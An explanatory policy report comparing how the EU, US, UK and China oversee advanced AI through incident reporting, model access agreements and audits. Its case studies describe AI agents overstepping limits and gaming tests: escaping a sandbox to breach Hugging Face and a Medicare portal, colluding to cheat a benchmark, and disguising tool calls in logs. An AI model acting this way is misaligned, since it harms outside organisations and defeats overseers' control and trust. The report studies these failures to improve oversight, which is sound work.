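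The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

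Aviation uses both mandatory and blame-free reporting. When an aircraft crashes, the law requires its operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates. NASA's blame-free scheme collects reports of the much more common small failures that nobody could otherwise find. Like the AI databases, NASA's collection can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report them. But it can reveal a confusing chart before a second crew misreads it.

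Candour matters at least as much for AI. Hoefer points out that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects its report to be used against it in court will have its lawyers write a guarded one. China's cybersecurity measures make reporting mandatory but offer one way to reduce this fear, since an operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time can receive a lighter penalty or none.

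The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have good commercial reasons to stay quiet about their worst failures, and the people harmed have no other way to find out. Confidential schemes also do little for victims. A hospital that lost access to its records for two days needs to know whose AI agent was responsible so it can recover its costs, and it can't learn that from an anonymised bulletin published the next year.

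Both can be satisfied if the two kinds of report are kept separate, as they are in aviation. Serious harm would require a mandatory report, with a short first deadline and no immunity. Reports of near misses would go in confidence to a body that can't punish anyone. The American arrangements of late 2026 only partly meet this standard. CAISSI is not a regulator, so it could plausibly play the role NASA plays in aviation. But the task force above it is partly led by the chairman of an agency that investigates AI companies, and the task force has announced that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated". An engineer would therefore have reason to hesitate before volunteering an embarrassing near miss. The relief that officials discussed in November might reassure her employer. But if it covered developers whose agents had done serious damage, it would protect them in the kind of case that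 aviation's waiver excludes.

Some of what makes incident reporting work in aviation won't transfer to AI. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a report about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills would practically identify its developer. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer may suffer little when its model fails in a hospital. The individual engineer or the worker who supervises an agent is a closer equivalent of the pilot. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but an engineer who saw an agent's attempt fail has usually seen a near miss, and the state's definition excludes most near misses.

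## What do model access agreements give governments, and how firm are they?

An incident report reaches an authority after something has gone wrong, and it contains mostly what the company chose to include. A model access agreement lets a government examine the model itself, often before its public release, though how much the government learns depends on what the developer lets it see.

### Levels of access

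Suppose the developer whose model runs the online shop's refund agent invites a government tester to examine the next version. It could offer any of these kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Whether the safeguards hold up against tricks | Whether a model that refuses a task could do it |
| Use with safeguards off | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How well the released version is protected |
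| The model's written reasoning | Whether it plans to cheat or suspects a test | Anything it doesn't write down |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Whether a little training removes its refusals or brings out a hidden skill | How it behaves in daily use |
| Weights | How the model works inside, in tests the developer can't watch | What the model has already done at the company |
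| Internal logs | What the model did when the company's own staff used it | Anything the logging software missed |
| Staff inside the laboratory | How the company reacts to a bad result | Whatever their hosts keep from them |

A tester with only an ordinary user's access to a model is in much the same position as a clever criminal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. If such an attack works, it shows that the safeguards are too weak, but if it fails, the experts still don't know whether the model could have given a correct answer.

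To find that out, they need a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI gave AISI such models when the institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

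Fine-tuning helps testers assess models that may be underperforming on purpose. If a model that fails a task succeeds after training on a few hundred worked examples, it probably had most of the skill already. Access to the weights gives testers the most freedom but carries the most risk for the developer, because a thief could copy them from a government laboratory and keep the model for good. A developer may therefore reasonably refuse to share them, even with a tester it trusts.

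A government with greater access to a model doesn't necessarily know more about what has happened at the company that developed it. A laboratory with the weights could run any experiment it liked and still not learn that the model had once deceived the developer's engineers, unless it also had the logs or an account from someone who was there.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* calls a "bait-and-switch" risk. This can happen without dishonesty. If a tester examines the refund model in March and the developer changes its filters in April, the March results may no longer apply to the version the shop uses.

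### From a promise to signed agreements

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the leading laboratories would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* identifies the laboratories as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* later explained that a public body should do the testing because evaluations for national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Without that knowledge, a company may be unable to judge whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

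The agreement reached at the AI summit in November 2023 was not firm in practice. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The parliamentary committee that found this asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

The US put its first arrangements in writing that August. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI policy. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including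 some of unreleased models. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part.

The British government says less about its agreements. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June, however, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

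Much about the American terms is also unclear. Neither of NIST's announcements includes an end date, a rule on who may publish the results or a right to delay a release. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the centre can recommend fixes but not require them. The Star reports that AISI's findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the American centre has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, the Mexican broadcaster N+'s version of an Associated Press story.

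An executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, created a second American route to model access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before their first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order applies to models whose hacking skills exceed a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the standards.

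Thirty days of government testing could postpone a release, but participation is voluntary. It is hard to say much more about how the scheme works because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations. AISI, which had tested Mythos 5, was not among them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

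AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. However, testing Astra couldn't show how Mythos 5.1 behaved. Mythos 5.1's predecessor had misbehaved more than any other model in AISI's July test, so AISI had a particular reason to want the new version.

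Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official describing it as "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

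One security argument for this order of events is that if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, as few people as possible should have it before the flaws are fixed. But Britain runs much of the same software, and if AISI has to wait, it will be later in warning British hospitals and banks. The policy may also have been less uniform than the official suggested, since AISI had tested Astra before release, although American testers may have finished with it first.

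Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Washington's request led the company to do so. Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. Anthropic referred to coordination with Washington, so the request probably played a part, but the company may also have had its own reasons to limit a dangerous model to a few customers.

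The practical loss varied by model. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can use it as any customer can, so it loses only time and the deeper kinds of access. However, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

British ministers raised the matter with the US government and the companies over several weeks, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). President Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

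Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example didn't show that those two had resumed sharing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that cooperation with OpenAI, at least, had continued.

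When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. His caution was justified, because the US made and withdrew its request within weeks, and neither step appears to have required a change in law.

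### What the EU can compel

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models that don't depend on the provider's agreement. Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from the provider. If those are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

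Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse access. The maximum fine is the same as for failing to report an incident. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million, or 3% of turnover.

| | AISI and CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Binding law |
| Usual timing | Before and after release | Mainly after the model reaches the EU market |
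| If the developer refuses | The tester goes without | The Commission can fine the developer |
| Power over a release | None in the published terms | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

There is little public evidence of how the Office has used these powers. The Act doesn't require it to announce a request for information or an evaluation, and it has to protect the trade secrets it obtains, so it could be using its powers without outsiders knowing. This makes it hard to judge whether developers take the threat of a fine seriously.

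The Office must consult the European AI Board before it evaluates a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access. Both steps are reasonable in a legal investigation but slow in an emergency. The Act also mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only selected American organisations can use, such as Mythos 5.1 in September. AISI's voluntary access, when it works, can therefore begin earlier than the EU's legal access.

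### Outsiders inside the companies

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, while AISI was still waiting for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

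An evaluator working inside a laboratory could see things that government testers don't see from a distance. If engineers restarted a training run an hour after an alarm, she could ask who had approved it and what they had checked. But companies offer this access through public promises rather than agreements with a regulator, and each can change or end its own. Much depends on who chooses the evaluator, what she may publish if the company objects, and whether she may go to the authorities when it ignores her.

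The White House Accord deals mainly with internal controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the promises: controls to monitor what the models can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent external auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

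Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in an opinion article in Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems and sets no deadlines for reporting them. They think it assumes that the laboratories will do most of the safety testing themselves, and leaves open what role the government would play in confirming the results. They propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. That seems sensible, because an auditor who finds a serious fault may prevent a profitable release, and the company currently decides whether to rehire her.

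The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements don't list them among the companies that agreed to testing. The announcements do list Microsoft, which didn't sign the accord.

### Budgets and independence

Access is only useful to a body that has the staff and computing power to run the tests, and here Britain is well ahead of the US. The published figures for the American centre disagree:

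| Source | CAISSI, per year | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| N+ | $10 million | About eight times as much per year |
| Delo | $15 million | Nearly $90 million per year |
| The Star | About $10 million | £360 million and about 100 staff |

The £360 million reported by The Star must cover several years if the annual figures are right. Judging by those figures, AISI has roughly six to eight times as much money as its American counterpart, although nearly all the companies whose models AISI tests are American. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

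CAISSI also lacks stable leadership. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry deserves more weight because the centre has already stopped publishing, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has changed its findings.

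### Cooperation and its price

The best argument for voluntary access is how well companies have cooperated. American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. Anthropic let both governments' testers attack several versions of its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and changed their design in response. A company that expected every finding to become evidence for a fine might hand over only what the law required. A regulator also can't easily demand a tool or test version that it doesn't know exists.

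A developer can end voluntary access, as the MPs discovered in 2024, but the arrangement has drawbacks even while it lasts. A tester that needs an invitation to see the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. The developer also decides which version to share, which safeguards to turn off and how many days the tester gets, so it can limit what the tester is likely to find without refusing anything.

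Legal requirements and voluntary cooperation can coexist. Google is subject to the AI Act in Europe and still voluntarily lets AISI test Gemini. A British or American statute could guarantee testers a minimum, such as two weeks with each new model before release and the right to publish a summary, and leave access to helpful-only variants and internal logs to negotiation. Testers would keep most of the companies' goodwill and would no longer lose all access if a company stopped cooperating.

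A statute would solve only part of the problem for Britain, though, because it could compel only companies that wanted to sell there and couldn't override an American export ban. The US imposed such a ban on Anthropic's models in June, and a member of the House of Lords complained that month that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes' notice.

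## How did the tools perform in the AI incidents of 2026?

All five oversight tools played a part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running an evaluation inside a technical sandbox, both companies kept logs and reported the breach, and outside researchers later examined the evidence under an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the researchers have each published an account, so the case is unusually well documented.

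### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It intended each agent to work without access to the internet or to other agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

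Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another and used it to plan how to cheat. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this unauthorised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal services. Isolation, credential protection and monitoring all failed.

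Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent used or who was running it.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August.

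### What the test and the sandbox did

The evaluation nearly produced a misleading score. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out correct answers without solving the tasks. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted those answers because it didn't check how an agent had reached them. The agents wrongly assumed that it did, so they kept looking for a way to get past this check. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not raise their scores. If they had submitted the answers, OpenAI might have credited its models with skills they had not shown.

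The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent expected to find the benchmark's solutions on the site. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that already has them.

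The test also showed, though it was not designed to measure this, that agents working together reached milestones none could have reached alone. This was partly because some of them risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the rest. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time would underestimate what a large group can do.

The sandbox's main purpose was to keep the agents away from other people's systems, and it failed. OpenAI had tested it, blocked direct internet access and limited what the agents could contact, but the agents found and combined flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI concluded that its barriers had to be independent of one another, and it is putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation.

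### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

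A third, more obvious warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

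Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did act on some of them, but it treated them as a fault in one piece of software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had come across it twice. Fixing a single flaw is reasonable if an ordinary intruder found it by luck, but it is much less reassuring if hundreds of agents are still searching for another.

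OpenAI also had monitoring software that might have caught the agents earlier. It used this software to check written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Future agents may misbehave in ways that no monitor has been tuned to detect.

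The alert that finally worked came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the active runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI was no longer dealing with the original attack on Hugging Face by then, but the delay gave the agents time to get much further into OpenAI's own network. AISI's staff, who faced a smaller problem in their July test, stopped every run within an hour.

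### What the logs made possible

Both companies' logs were useful after the attack. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used AI models to sort through them and reconstructed the attack in hours, including which credentials the agents had touched. This work would usually take days. AI had also helped Hugging Face detect the attack by picking out related signals from routine security data.

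Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from a hacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines. It now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. A hospital or small business without the staff to do this could be unable to use the best tools on the day of an attack.

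The investigators had far more material at OpenAI. METR worked with the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It estimates that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had also disguised tool calls so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages, but it couldn't rule this out, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. An earlier copy, stored out of the agents' reach, would have shown whether any messages were missing.

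METR had too much evidence to read in full, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR noticed no lies from them but says it is not confident that it would have detected any. Its main counts are probably sound because several data sources support them, but its descriptions of what the agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

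### Who reported, and who got inside

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and warned its users to replace their access credentials before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its models to the attack, and told the public a day later. This was quick, but it came a week after the attack ended. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but adds that the case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. California's reporting law probably did not require OpenAI to file a report, because nobody was hurt.

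Model access agreements offered little protection before the incident because they mainly cover models that a developer plans to release, and this research model was for internal use only. Government testers could have examined every product OpenAI sold without learning that the model existed.

Outside access helped more after the event. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

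OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on its own network, its internal inquiry and its planned repairs. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise. But it also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

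These terms left OpenAI itself to explain why staff let the test continue after 27 June, which is the most useful question for other developers. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations that would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

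### Three cases that took months to surface

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test that was not a hacking exercise. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any sign that the agent saw personal medical records.

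The breach happened on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, which it found on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity for misbehaviour. It then took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed a public mailbox that security researchers use to report flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal* quotes OpenAI's explanation for the 30 days, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The government set up a taskforce to examine the case, including whether anyone had committed a crime.

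The Australian side was slow too. The portal had refused the agent's requests, but no Australian system raised an alarm when the agent found a way in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why no alarm was raised. Services Australia took five days to pass OpenAI's email to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that also show delays in Canberra.

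Anthropic's breaches of three organisations began in April, during tests it had set up incorrectly. The company found them by searching its old records after the attack on Hugging Face, and disclosed them on 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the first breach.

Google's case is the least well documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says a Gemini model gained access to three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed this around 19 September. Anthropic's incidents started a month before Google's, although the report calls Google's the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems.

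| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April | May |
| Detection | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | OpenAI, 11 August | Anthropic, July | Unknown |
| Developer's notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to a government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
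| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 30 July | About 19 September |
| Days from the start of the event to disclosure | 5 | 98 | 91 to 120 | 111 to 141 |

The public learned soonest about the Hugging Face breach, the only one that the victim is known to have detected itself. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the developer had to find the breach in its own records, and the public waited about three months or longer to hear of it. Hugging Face is a technology company that uses its own AI models to monitor its security data, so few other victims can be expected to detect breaches as well.

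Without Hugging Face's announcement, some of the other cases might have taken even longer to come out. Anthropic's search and the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach both came after it. Typical delays could also be longer than those in the table, which includes only incidents that someone has discovered and made public. An agent may have entered another network in April without anyone having noticed yet.

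### What worked

Investigators could work out what had happened to Hugging Face because both it and OpenAI kept the evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it saved the contents. Each company later found traces in its own records that matched the other's, so they could link their investigations within a day. If only one side had kept such records, an attacker might have stayed unidentified for much longer.

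OpenAI also let outsiders see unflattering material. METR received more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and published the finding that hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company. METR considers this an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for access, but it would be better if investigators could also set the scope.

The most disruptive response was to stop work. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym completely, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model. Staff had reported the whole family of related models shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running six days later. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

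During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences and moved staff to security work, which it said significantly set back its research. This shows that a leading developer can interrupt training when it is worried enough. But OpenAI decided when to pause, which work to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart, and a competitor in the same position might have chosen differently.

### Mistakes, or a gap in the system?

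By September the breach had drawn attention well beyond the industry, and the UN's scientific panel on AI issued a brief on the case. The breach and the other incidents can be interpreted in two main ways.

One view is that engineers made familiar mistakes and have since corrected them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes close to this view, arguing that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new and that the lasting lessons, such as isolating whatever runs code and watching the accounts that machines use, are older than AI agents. OpenAI's repairs also fit it well. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Responders are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is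 false.

These repairs probably make a repeat of the same attack much less likely, but METR's investigation did not cover them. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. This result is encouraging but of limited use, because evaluators often remove such protections on purpose. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent that finds a way out can be enough for an attack.

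The other reading is that the incidents show a gap that no single company can repair. Their technical causes had little in common. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed sandbox, Anthropic's tests had an internet connection though the company had told its models there was none, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking up health statistics. Better sandboxes would have helped in the first two cases, but probably not in the third, where the agent needed the web to do its job. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and those developers won't have to adopt its repairs.

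The engineering explanation accounts fairly well for how the agents got out, but poorly for how long the victims waited to hear about it. OpenAI was able to act quickly, since it told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection. By then Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia, which had noticed nothing.

With a short first message, the agency could have started checking its server in August. OpenAI did have some reason to check the facts first, because a false alarm would have wasted the Australians' time and damaged its own credibility. On 26 August OpenAI promised clearer internal rules on who decides when to notify affected parties. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days, and it sent the email 15 days later.

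## Are the tools connected to one another?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, but it lacked clear rules for turning such a discovery into a warning, and its email to Australia went out a month later. The log and the report both existed in the end. What failed was the step between them. Steps like this can rest on law or on voluntary practice, or they can be missing altogether. Four of them matter most to an overseer:

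| Connection | EU | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad evaluation leads to a report | Law, for the most powerful models | Partly law in California, otherwise voluntary | Voluntary | Law, mainly for banned content |
| A report gives an authority a right to the logs | Law, on request | No AI law, only general investigative powers | No AI law, only other regulators' powers | Law, for computer networks |
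| A sandbox failure reaches other laboratories | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | No known duty |
| An incident changes the next evaluation | Law, in general terms | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law, for banned content |

### When a test goes badly

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a risk report with evaluation results for each new model, around the time it goes on sale. The office can therefore learn of an alarming score before the model has hurt anyone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission has also asked about ten companies with the most advanced models for safety information. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate those models, which should make the answers easier to compare.

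In the US, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, while the federal government has improvised. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House reportedly told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of its hacking skills, and planned to approve early customers one by one. Hashim was glad that the government had acted at all, but noted that it had no defined standard for a safe release, so developers can't prepare to meet one.

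A draft bill from the same month would make the connection more predictable. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the government's testing centre would license outside auditors, and developers of the most advanced models would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it had kept its own promises. The draft did not oblige companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to one of the sponsors said a later version would.

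In Britain, AISI knows about bad results from its own tests, but no statute requires developers to share theirs. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a security assessment of any public-facing service that could sway opinion before it launches. These assessments mostly concern banned content, so a model that is good at breaking into networks could still pass.

### When an authority wants the logs

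No jurisdiction gives regulators automatic access to logs when they receive an incident report. EU officials have to request the logs, and their right to do so for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until December 2027. The AI Office can already demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models.

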